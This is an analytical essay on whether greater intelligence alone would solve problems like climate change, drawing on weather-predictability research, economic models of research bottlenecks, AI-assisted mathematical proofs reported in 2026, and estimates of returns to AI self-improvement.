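# Would greater intelligence alone solve problems such as climate change? What limits technical progress driven by intelligence

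## The claim that intelligence is the main limit, and how to test it

Several leaders of AI companies, and some futurists before them, believe that a shortage of intelligence is the main obstacle to curing disease, ending poverty and stopping climate change. Intelligence here means the ability to work out what is true and what to do by reasoning from available information. They expect that a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, would solve most of these problems. Critics reply that people often already know the solution but lack the money, machines, time, working institutions or political will to carry it out.

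*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a philosophical chapter for the forthcoming book *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*, describes proposals to speed up AI development despite its demand for energy and water, on the promise that the resulting superintelligence would resolve the climate crisis. This trade-off makes sense only if a lack of intelligence is what holds climate policy back.

People who call intelligence the main limit may be making any of three claims. The help claim is that more intelligence would help with most problems, which hardly anyone denies. The scarcity claim is that intelligence is the scarcest input to solving most problems, so adding more of anything else achieves little. The sufficiency claim, the strongest, is that enough intelligence would solve most problems with no other change in the world. The three are easy to confuse, but intelligence could be the scarcest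 input today and still be far from sufficient, because once it is plentiful, something else becomes the scarcest.

### Who holds which version

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, has stated the claim most boldly. In a conversation at Stanford reported by McDowell (2026), he recalled his 2010 pitch to investors: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." He added that "we really meant it", and Fortune (2026) quoted him restating the mission in nearly the same words. Taken literally, this is the sufficiency claim. But Hassabis was describing a pitch, which doesn't argue for the claim, and "use it" could include extensive work in laboratories, trials and factories. On a more cautious reading, he meant that people should work on intelligence first because it speeds up everything else, which requires only the scarcity claim.

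Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, makes the scarcity claim almost word for word in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He calls intelligence and energy "the fundamental limiters on human progress", expects both to become abundant in the 2030s, and writes that with them "(and good governance)", "we can theoretically have anything else". He describes the pair as ideas and "the ability to make ideas happen". The second phrase covers mining, manufacturing and transport as well as electricity, and later in the essay he imagines robots that run a whole supply chain and build more robots. He mentions good governance only in brackets, though it may be most of the problem for climate change. Altman therefore comes close to claiming that intelligence, physical capacity and competent government would be sufficient together, not that intelligence would be sufficient alone.

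Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejects two extremes in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He does not think a superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, because building hardware and running biological experiments take time. He finds it just as implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little because data or social factors set the pace. He expects a "messy admixture" of the two that differs by field. He therefore does not hold the sufficiency claim, but he strongly believes the help claim in nearly every field and something like the scarcity claim for biological discovery, where he forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

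The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the classic objection to that last claim in 2008, before any of these statements. *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, named the belief that problems can be solved just by thinking about them smartly enough. It criticised a scenario popular among believers in the Singularity, a supposed point at which self-improving AI makes progress almost instantaneous. In the scenario, a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power, solves the folding problem for artificial proteins within hours, emails orders to laboratories that synthesise peptides, and two days later has the ingredients of a device that builds further nanotechnology.

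Kelly saw this as "a confusion between intelligence and work". He argued that nobody can deduce how a cell ages from the existing literature, because the data needed do not exist yet. Experiments have to produce them, and experiments on living cells can go only as fast as the cells' metabolism allows. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulation helps only partly, because somebody still has to check its results against the real process, which takes as long as it did before.

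Kelly asserts that the existing literature is not enough, and for ageing he is probably right, but how much undiscovered knowledge published results contain is an empirical question. Amodei points to CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s, but which took another 25 years for anyone to recognise as a general tool for editing genes. Some of those years presumably went on necessary experiments, so the example does not show that thought alone would have closed the gap, but it does suggest that a lack of thought contributed to the delay. Kelly had no doubt that a super AI could accelerate science, so he and Amodei agree that greater intelligence would help, and they even agree about the collider. They disagree about how much it would accelerate science, which neither of them measured.

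### What counts as intelligence

Part of the dispute is about what "intelligence" means. Amodei defines it in a footnote as a general problem-solving ability that includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. But his forecasts concern what he calls "powerful AI", which also gives directions to people, orders materials, directs experiments and controls laboratory equipment, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. The forecasts therefore assume a workforce with access to laboratories, and presumably a budget, as well as intelligence. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which includes "general wisdom and social skills".

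The claim that intelligence is the main limit cannot be proved wrong if "intelligence" includes persuading, organising and building. Suppose a cheap vaccine exists, but children in one district go without it because the health ministry will not pay for refrigerators. A defender of the claim can always reply that a truly superior intelligence would have persuaded the minister, raised the money elsewhere or organised the clinics. Every delay then counts as a shortage of intelligence, whatever caused it. The claim becomes true more or less by definition, and it does not help anyone decide what to fund next.

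The narrower definition excludes money, machines, legal authority and new measurements. Working out which argument might persuade the minister counts as reasoning, but the minister's agreement does not. Real AI systems will act as well as think, so an optimist may object that this definition makes the test unfair. An AI that runs a laboratory may get far more out of it than people do, but the laboratory, which someone had to build, would still be part of the explanation.

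*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* raises the further difficulty that "more intelligence" is underspecified until one names the ability and the task. Cognitive abilities vary along many dimensions, as a comparison of bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees shows, and an ability that helps one animal may be useless to another. The paper criticizes enthusiasts for seldom specifying the ability and the task, and for saying very little about how superhuman abilities would solve poverty or global warming.

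### What intelligence needs beside it

Amodei tries to get that far with a concept from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does little once the planes have run out. Economists call such inputs complements. Amodei proposes looking at the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster or better a task gets when one applies a little more intelligence and changes nothing else. Where those returns are low, some complement is missing, and he lists five candidates.

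The first limit on Amodei's list is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at fixed rates, people take time to answer, and many experiments have to run in sequence because each builds on the last, so a large project may have a minimum duration that greater intelligence can't shorten. The second is the need for data. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. The third is intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, and even the most powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now. The fourth is constraints from humans, including laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei's examples are nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators, which all work but which regulation or misplaced fear has held back. The fifth is physical laws, such as the speed of light and the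 minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

Amodei regards few of these limits as permanent, apart from the physical laws. He argues that, given time, intelligence "routes around" many obstacles that look fixed in the short run. AI might develop ways to learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals, design and help build the bigger accelerator, or improve the system of clinical trials so that each trial costs less. This is a serious reply to Kelly, who treats the pace of experiment as given, but developing a workaround usually requires some of the slow work it is meant to replace. Before anyone can trust cells in a dish to replace animals, for example, researchers have to run animal experiments to show that the two agree. Amodei allows for this when he says that the key question is how fast it all happens and in what order. He also expects AI to help build still more powerful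 AI, but thinks the effect will be smaller than many imagine because the other inputs will still limit the pace.

### The limit of weather prediction

Intrinsic complexity seems the hardest limit to overcome. Meteorologists have tried to measure it, and their experience shows that such a limit can be real but that it is hard to be sure where it lies.

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecast's error doubles every day, measuring today's weather ten times more accurately extends the forecast by a little over three days, and the next tenfold improvement adds the same again. The atmosphere may be even harder to predict than this. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors grow faster at smaller scales. Tim Palmer explains in Physics Today that a bigger computer can use grid boxes half the size, but errors in the smaller motions it can then represent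 double sooner, so the finer grid does not turn a seven-day forecast into a fourteen-day one. If the first halving of the grid added three and a half days to a seven-day forecast, and each later halving added half as many as the one before, the forecast range would approach 14 days but never exceed it, however powerful the computer was.

In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues estimated that weather in the middle latitudes can be predicted about two weeks ahead at most. They used the European forecasting centre's 9-kilometre model and a 3-kilometre American one. With the American model they ran twin experiments, starting the model twice from almost identical conditions and measuring how long the two simulated atmospheres stayed alike. According to Penn State, Zhang's university, reliable forecasts for these latitudes already reach nine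 or ten days, and new technology might add four or five more over the coming decades. After two other scientists questioned the method, Zhang's co-authors defended the result in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020). They wrote that forecasts could gain at most five days, even with a nearly perfect model and a tenth of today's uncertainty about the starting conditions.

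Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, dispute the limit. They used GraphCast, an AI model trained on decades of past weather, to make two forecasts for every day of 2020. Using the weather that followed, they calculated which small changes to each starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes, and repeated the process. This reduced the average error at ten days by 86%. In 61 forecasts tuned over 32 days, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and detectable skill lasted 33. The changes were about as large as the ordinary uncertainty in estimates of the atmosphere's state, so the true starting state could have been close to the tuned one.

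Forecasters can't use this method in advance, because it requires the weather they are trying to predict. They could add the average of all the corrections to a new starting state, but when Vonich and Hakim tried that, the error fell by only 1 to 2%. The tuned states cut the error at four days by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, which suggests that some of the tuning compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

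AI weather models may also not be the right tool for this question. LMU Munich's *Current AI weather models cannot simulate the butterfly effect* (2024) reported that small initial errors grow very slowly in such a model, which would therefore overestimate how predictable the atmosphere is. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the fault to the training data, which leave out fast, small motions. When they ran the version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward one hour at a time instead of the 24-hour version, errors grew rapidly and the range of skilful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

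Vonich and Hakim do have an answer, because they checked their forecasts against the real atmosphere rather than a simulated twin. If some starting state lets a model follow the real weather for four weeks, small-scale errors may disturb the large-scale pattern less than Lorenz thought. I don't think this evidence refutes the two-week limit, but it is no longer safe to call the limit settled.

This is mixed evidence on whether intelligence is the main limit. Forecasting at the longer range would require knowing the current state of the atmosphere much better, which would take both new measurements and smarter use of existing ones. Nobody has worked out how much of each is needed. Claimed limits also deserve some suspicion. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an estimate that forecasting from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data, but AI models trained on about 40 years of data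 now beat the best physics-based models on many measures.

### How much bottlenecks can cost

Amodei lists the limits but doesn't say how large they are. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) offers a way to calculate their effects. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, treats research as a large set of tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do a share γ (gamma). M is the machines' average productivity at the tasks they do, and θ (theta) describes how the tasks combine.

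The parameter θ determines how the results of different tasks are averaged. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, so strong results on one task can make up for poor results on another. When θ is below zero, the weakest results dominate. At θ = −1 the tasks combine as a harmonic mean, and as θ falls towards minus infinity the slowest task alone determines the overall pace, which is the extreme weak-link case. Economists express the same idea as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Here it equals 1/(1 − θ), and a value below one means that the inputs are complements.

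A laboratory with a fixed budget D then spends it as well as it can. Jones's equation 8 gives the resulting rate of progress. Without the terms that stay constant in what follows, it reads:

progress = D ÷ [γ(μ/M)^b + (1 − γ)(w/H)^b]^(1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

Here μ/M is what a unit of work costs when a machine does it, and w/H is what it costs when a person does. Suppose that both start at the same figure, c. The bracket is then c^b, and progress is D/c. Now let the machines become infinitely good. Their cost per unit of work falls to zero, and since b is positive whenever θ is below zero, the machine term disappears. The bracket shrinks to (1 − γ)c^b, and progress becomes D ÷ [(1 − γ)^(1/b) × c]. Divide the new rate by the old one and both D and c cancel:

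largest possible speed-up = (1 − γ)^(−1/b) = (1 − γ)^(−(1 − 1/θ))

At θ = −1 the exponent is −2, so automating half the tasks gives at most 4 times the progress, and automating nine tenths gives at most 100 times. Under the strictest bottlenecks the exponent is −1, and these limits fall to 2 times and 10 times.

| Share of tasks that machines do | θ = −1/2 | θ = −1 | Strictest bottlenecks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
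| One quarter | 2.4 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| One half | 8 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| Nine tenths | 1,000 times | 100 times | 10 times |

If half the tasks cost nothing, the laboratory can spend the freed money on the other half and do twice as much of each. When the slowest task limits the whole project, this doubles the amount of research. At θ = −1, the abundance of the free tasks also helps, and research increases to four times its original level. Much of this gain depends on the freed money buying more work. If there were no more clinicians to hire or microscopes to buy, research would only double at θ = −1, and it would not increase at all under the strictest bottlenecks.

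Assuming equal starting costs makes the potential gains from AI look too large. Laboratories already use machines where they are cheaper, and the cheaper the machines are, the less of the budget AI could save by replacing them. Jones therefore works from spending. Equipment, materials and buildings take roughly a third of research budgets in the United States, and infinite productivity across all of that would multiply progress by 2.25 at θ = −1. If AI could replace only half of it, the multiple would be 1.44. For a tenfold acceleration at the same θ, AI would have to take over about half of the tasks that people now do, however productive it was at the tasks machines already do.

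Jones offers two kinds of evidence on how strong the bottlenecks are. The first is a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields, found θ below zero in all of them, and put the median field at about −1. The study compared teams of people, not people with machines, so applying its estimate to AI is an assumption. The second is an argument from experience. Jones notes that his computer inverts in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up to match. He also notes that AlphaFold, the Nobel-winning AI system that predicts protein structures, has not by itself done much to speed up drug design as a whole. Both examples fit strong bottlenecks, but they would also fit weaker ones if matrix inversion and structure prediction are small shares of the work.

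The formula gives an initial speed-up, and Jones expects later gains to be smaller in fields where each advance makes the next one harder to find. The formula also holds γ fixed, whereas Amodei's idea of routing around obstacles amounts, in Jones's terms, to raising γ. As γ approaches one, the ceiling on the speed-up disappears. In pure mathematics or software design, where nearly every task is cognitive, γ may already be close to one. In drug development and particle physics, experiments are a large share of the work, so even a superintelligence might speed up progress only modestly.

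### Questions for each case

Solving a problem such as climate change also takes deployment, which means putting a known solution into use at the scale of the problem. Jones's equation doesn't cover the nurses, power lines or treaties that deployment can require. A fair test therefore has to follow a problem from the first idea to the last person who needed the solution. Eight cases allow this, from mathematical problems that reasoning alone could settle to climate agreements that need many governments to act.

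Dates are the most useful evidence. If the materials and measurements needed for an idea existed long before anyone had it, that supports the scarcity claim. A long delay between the idea and the solution counts against the claim, unless someone can name a plan that nobody had thought of and that would have shortened the delay. Testing the claim on each case therefore means asking what reasoning supplied, what else the solution needed, how long that took, and whether more intelligence could have shortened the wait.

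## Mathematical problems solved by reasoning alone

If greater intelligence alone can solve any problems, it should be able to solve those in pure mathematics, because a proof needs no laboratory, scarce materials or permission. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. This section examines four of them.

The oldest of these problems is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which concerns prime numbers. A formula gives the approximate number of primes below any given number, and Bernhard Riemann's conjecture sets a tight limit on its error. Below a trillion, there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the formula is off by about 38,000. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann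 hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Yang–Mills theories describe force fields such as the one that binds atomic nuclei. Physicists calculated with them for half a century without a proof that the equations define a consistent theory in four dimensions. OpenAI announced its results on this question on 26 October, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, a committee of five outside experts, accepted the proof for the "pure" theory, which has force carriers but no matter particles, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026). Proving that the theory exists is half of the Yang–Mills problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems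 for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The other half, a proof that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, was still open in late November.

OpenAI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic puzzles, and Anthropic published its own refutation within a day. Then, on 2 December, Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem.

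### A counterexample, step by step

The invariant subspace problem is about linear operators, which are rules that turn one vector into another and preserve addition and scaling. Multiplying by a matrix is the familiar example. Every square matrix of complex numbers has an eigenvector, a nonzero vector that the matrix just multiplies by a number. The line through that vector is an invariant subspace because the matrix sends every point on the line to a point on the same line.

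Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar always holds when vectors have infinitely many entries. They restricted the question to a Hilbert space, where lengths and angles behave as in ordinary geometry, and to operators that never lengthen a vector by more than some fixed factor. The invariant subspace must contain its own limit points and cannot be only the zero vector or the whole space. For example, one operator moves every entry of a list one place to the right and puts a zero in front. It has no eigenvectors, but it sends any list that starts with a zero to another such list, so those lists form an invariant subspace.

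To answer no, Claude had to construct an operator T without any such subspace. This requires that, for every nonzero vector x, combinations of x, Tx, T²x and so on come arbitrarily close to every vector in the space. If they failed to do so for even one x, those combinations and their limits would form an invariant subspace, and T would not be a counterexample. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) explains that Claude built T out of stacks of tiny shifting blocks.

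Anthropic released a paper and a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing out every logical step so that a small program, called a kernel, can verify it. The auditors at Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof in an isolated environment and ran it through three kernels written in different languages, all of which accepted it. They found no uses of "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

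They also unfolded the definitions to check that the theorem was about Hilbert spaces. Counterexamples in the more general Banach spaces had been known since the 1980s, so a proof about those would not have been new. A kernel confirms only that a theorem follows from the definitions. People still have to check that it is the theorem they wanted, as Yates (2026) pointed out about the Riemann proof in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*.

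The audit was complete four days after the release. By comparison, specialists had never confirmed a 2023 preprint by Per Enflo that argued for the opposite answer in Hilbert spaces. Enflo had built the first Banach-space counterexample.

### Why reasoning was enough

Even enormous proofs can be checked quickly. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. In September OpenAI had settled another Millennium problem by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Formalising and verifying that proof took 17 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

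An AI can therefore try an idea, find the error and try again without waiting for anything outside the computer. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes. Anthropic (2026) stated in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that its model found the core algorithm for the logic puzzles with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output, or roughly ten million words. All this takes a lot of computing, but the computing is used to produce the intelligence, and nobody had to build a separate instrument or wait for a cell to divide.

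The dates also support the scarcity claim, but less strongly than "167 years" suggests. Modern proofs use mathematics that did not exist in Riemann's day, and Anthropic's 3-SAT paper alone cites 92 earlier works. Stronger evidence comes from a conjecture of Paul Erdős that an OpenAI model disproved with familiar tools. The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told the magazine that once a problem has a reputation for being hard, experts and students spend less time on it, so it stays unsolved. Such problems needed more hours of competent thought in the right direction, which is a shortage of intelligence, but filling it may not require a superhuman mind.

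AI still fails to solve most of the open mathematical problems it is given. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, and Fortnow (2026) noted in *Open No More* that OpenAI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it tried. These failures are consistent with the claim that intelligence is scarce in mathematics, because an unsolved problem in pure mathematics usually needs a new idea. They also show that mathematics could still use much more intelligence than is available.

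### A presumed limit that was false

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is based on a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n switches and a list of rules, each of the form "A is on, or B is off, or C is on". The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. There are 2ⁿ settings, so trying them all with 100 switches takes about 10³⁰ attempts. Computer scientists had found much faster methods by August 2026, when the record, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, was about 1.307ⁿ steps, or some 400 billion for 100 switches.

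In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that such improvements have a limit. They proposed that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Nobody proved this, but researchers used it to derive many results about other problems, all of the form "if the hypothesis is true, no algorithm can do much better than this".

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explained the new result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out minor factors, OpenAI's algorithm takes

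2^(O(n × log log n ÷ √log n)) steps.

Apart from a constant factor, which the O leaves unspecified, the exponent is n multiplied by a fraction that shrinks towards zero as n grows. For large enough puzzles, it is therefore less than cn, whatever c is. This makes the hypothesis false, along with a stricter version of it. Results derived from the two hypotheses have lost their support, though Fortnow stressed that they may still be true.

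Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident in unproved assumptions that certain problems are hard, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. His examples included the strict version of the hypothesis and the unique games conjecture. Ten years later AI refuted the first and proved the second. A limit that everyone assumes but nobody has proved may therefore turn out to be real or not.

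This is a reason to hesitate before declaring something beyond a superintelligence, but only when the supposed limit is a guess about what clever people or machines could find. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was such a guess. Kelly's point that experiments on cells run no faster than the cells' metabolism is about something people can observe, and a better algorithm doesn't weaken it.

Fortnow still makes an exception for the P versus NP problem, which asks, roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every puzzle whose answers it can quickly check. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he expected no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", because showing that the answer is no would mean ruling out every possible fast algorithm. A reader objected that proving the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, also required ruling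 out every denser arrangement, and mathematicians eventually did it. The October refutation gives the reader only a little support, because refuting the hypothesis took one good algorithm rather than a proof that none exists.

### Faster only on paper

The new algorithm has no practical use. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien used OpenAI's parameters to calculate that the method just tries every setting unless a puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a puzzle that large.

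A rough calculation shows why the threshold is so high. It assumes that the hidden constant is one, which is generous, and uses base-2 logarithms. At n = 65,536, the fraction log log n ÷ √log n equals 1, so the algorithm saves nothing. At n = 2^256, or about 10⁷⁷, the fraction is still one half. The algorithm would not beat the old 1.307ⁿ record until n reached roughly 2^560, which is far more switches than there are atoms in the observable universe.

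People who need to solve such puzzles use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). It guesses settings until it hits a contradiction, then adds a rule that prevents it from repeating the mistake. It can be extremely slow in the worst case but works well on many puzzles that arise in practice. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow wrote that the new algorithm "will never beat" CDCL. The hypothesis is false, but this will not speed up practical work such as scheduling a factory or testing a chip.

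### What stayed scarce

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accepted that AI can now solve major open problems, but objected that AI companies use these problems as a benchmark, whereas mathematicians want solutions mainly for the understanding they bring. They argued that rushed announcements leave too little time to write papers properly, draw out the new ideas and cite earlier work, as summarised in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经. They also worried about students, who learn to do research by struggling with problems.

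Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that these objections "will not age well". He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that the meaning of understanding has always changed. For example, mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is thousands of pages long, more than any one person can absorb. A community of mathematicians may have to interpret what an AI produces, and he saw nothing necessarily wrong with that.

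The Riemann proof would take many people a long time to work through. Romero (2026) reported in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version and passed 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". People now know that the hypothesis is true without knowing why. Fortnow described this difference in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026). As a graduate student, he checked every step of a difficult proof but could not explain the intuition behind it when his adviser asked.

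Experts have made some other proofs easier to understand. Two computer scientists posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days, and human experts worked through an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). AI can also help explain proofs. Fortnow finds that Claude writes them up better than the OpenAI model that found many of them. So greater intelligence may relieve part of this shortage, but human readers still have limited time for a growing number of proofs.

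Credit is harder to settle because it depends on people agreeing. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) described a dispute over outside mathematicians' unpublished research in connection with the Navier–Stokes proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues accepted the Yang–Mills proof but found that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it built on. Universities also have to decide whom to hire when AI can write a candidate's papers. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) reported a proposal from a group of theorists to consider at most three works per candidate from July 2026 onwards and test how well the candidate understands them.

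### Where a proof cannot decide

The Yang–Mills result lies on the border between mathematics and physics. It shows that a theory is consistent, but many consistent theories don't describe our world. Physicists trust Yang–Mills theory because decades of collider experiments agree with it. They have many candidate theories for physics beyond the known particles but, as Amodei observed, too little data to choose between them.

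The Higgs boson shows how long that choice can take. Peter Higgs and other theorists worked out the idea behind it in 1964, largely with pen and paper. Experimenters detected the particle in 2012, after building a collider in a 27-kilometre tunnel under the French–Swiss border. Better ideas about magnets and detectors might have cut some of those 48 years. But designers in the United States already knew how to build a collider with almost three times the design energy of the European one. Congress cancelled it in 1993, when its tunnel in Texas was partly dug, mainly because of its rising cost.

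## What limits AI research besides ideas

AI research needs experiments too, but they run on computers, so the physical world limits it more than mathematics and less than physics. The field is especially important to the argument because it produces intelligence. If AI systems can design better ones on the machines that already exist, any shortage of intelligence could end within a few years. If every improvement also takes more chips, the shortage will end only as fast as companies can build and pay for those chips.

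People call this process recursive self-improvement. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that once a machine could design even better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Economists have since tried to work out when this would happen, and several of the conditions they found depend on inputs other than intelligence.

### The loop and its inputs

Each turn of the loop starts when a researcher, human or AI, proposes a change, such as a new way to choose a model's training text. The laboratory tests the change on small models, because a full-sized test would cost too much. If the change helps, it goes into the next large model, which first learns to predict text and then practises tasks such as writing code. The laboratory then uses the finished model in the next round of proposals and experiments.

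Reasoning can produce ideas, experiment designs and code, but AI research also needs computing power to run the experiments, train the final model and run the AI systems doing the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. OpenAI's researchers could have skipped most of those experiments if they had been able to work out by thinking alone which ideas would succeed. A greater intelligence would probably choose its experiments better, but nobody knows how many it could skip.

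Data is harder to classify. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public data collections and model designs from 2019 to 2025. The newer data cut the computing power needed for a given result 12-fold, and the newer designs 3.7-fold. Some of the gain from data came from reasoning about how to filter web pages, and some came simply from collecting far more of them. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, and that "we're not generating more internet", so this source of progress could stall unless text written by AI can replace new human writing.

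### When progress speeds up and when it fades

Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed set of computers. If a new algorithm halves the computing power each AI researcher needs, the laboratory can run twice as many of them, which doubles its research effort. Further progress depends on the returns to research effort, meaning how much progress a given increase in effort produces. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles.

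If the AI researchers never duplicate each other's work, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With a first doubling that takes 12 months, the next three go like this:

| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 15 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 4 years |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 2.6 years |

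If r is below 1, each improvement enables less research than the next one requires, so progress fades; if r is above 1, progress speeds up. At r = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about 41 months, which no real system could achieve. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that friction usually makes such growth level off into an S-curve long before that point, but that nobody knows where this would happen for AI.

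*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, provides the best-known historical evidence on how much effort research takes. For decades, chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Bloom and colleagues found that by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. New ideas took steadily more effort to find even though chip design had plenty of talented people throughout.

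Progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, as long as research capacity grows faster than the difficulty does. Over about four decades, transistor density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of effort brought roughly five doublings of density (r ≈ 5). With r that far above 1, the chip industry would have accelerated if its products could have done research. Chips could not do that, and each generation also needed more expensive factories, which a count of researchers leaves out.

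For AI software, the estimates are much closer to the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects central estimates of r from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models. All of them are based on years when computers were also improving quickly. If bigger experiments produced some of the progress that these estimates credit to researchers, r for reasoning alone is lower.

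### Whether reasoning can replace computing power

Ten times as many AI researchers might just end up waiting for the same computers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out whether this would happen by estimating the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour. As in Benjamin Jones's model, a value below one means the two are complements.

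They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If computing can replace people, companies should have spent a larger share of their money on it. If the two are complements, companies would still have bought more computing per person, but its share of their spending would have fallen.

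In the first version of the model, the input is raw computing power. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so when the relative price of computing fell by 1%, companies used about 2.6% more of it per employee. Computing and reasoning are therefore strong substitutes in this version, and a laboratory short of chips could compensate by having its researchers think harder about which experiments to run.

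The second version counts experiments close in size to the company's largest models. These models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation was getting cheaper. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to computing, as one would expect if experiments and people are complements. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, more reasoning without more large experiments produces no extra progress.

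The two versions give different results because they rest on different assumptions about what researchers can learn from small models. Researchers can make a lot of progress with cheap computing if small experiments stay equally useful as the largest models grow, but not if the experiments have to grow too. A more intelligent researcher might need fewer large experiments because they might be better at predicting the results from small ones. Whitfill and Wu's model doesn't include this possibility, since it holds that skill fixed.

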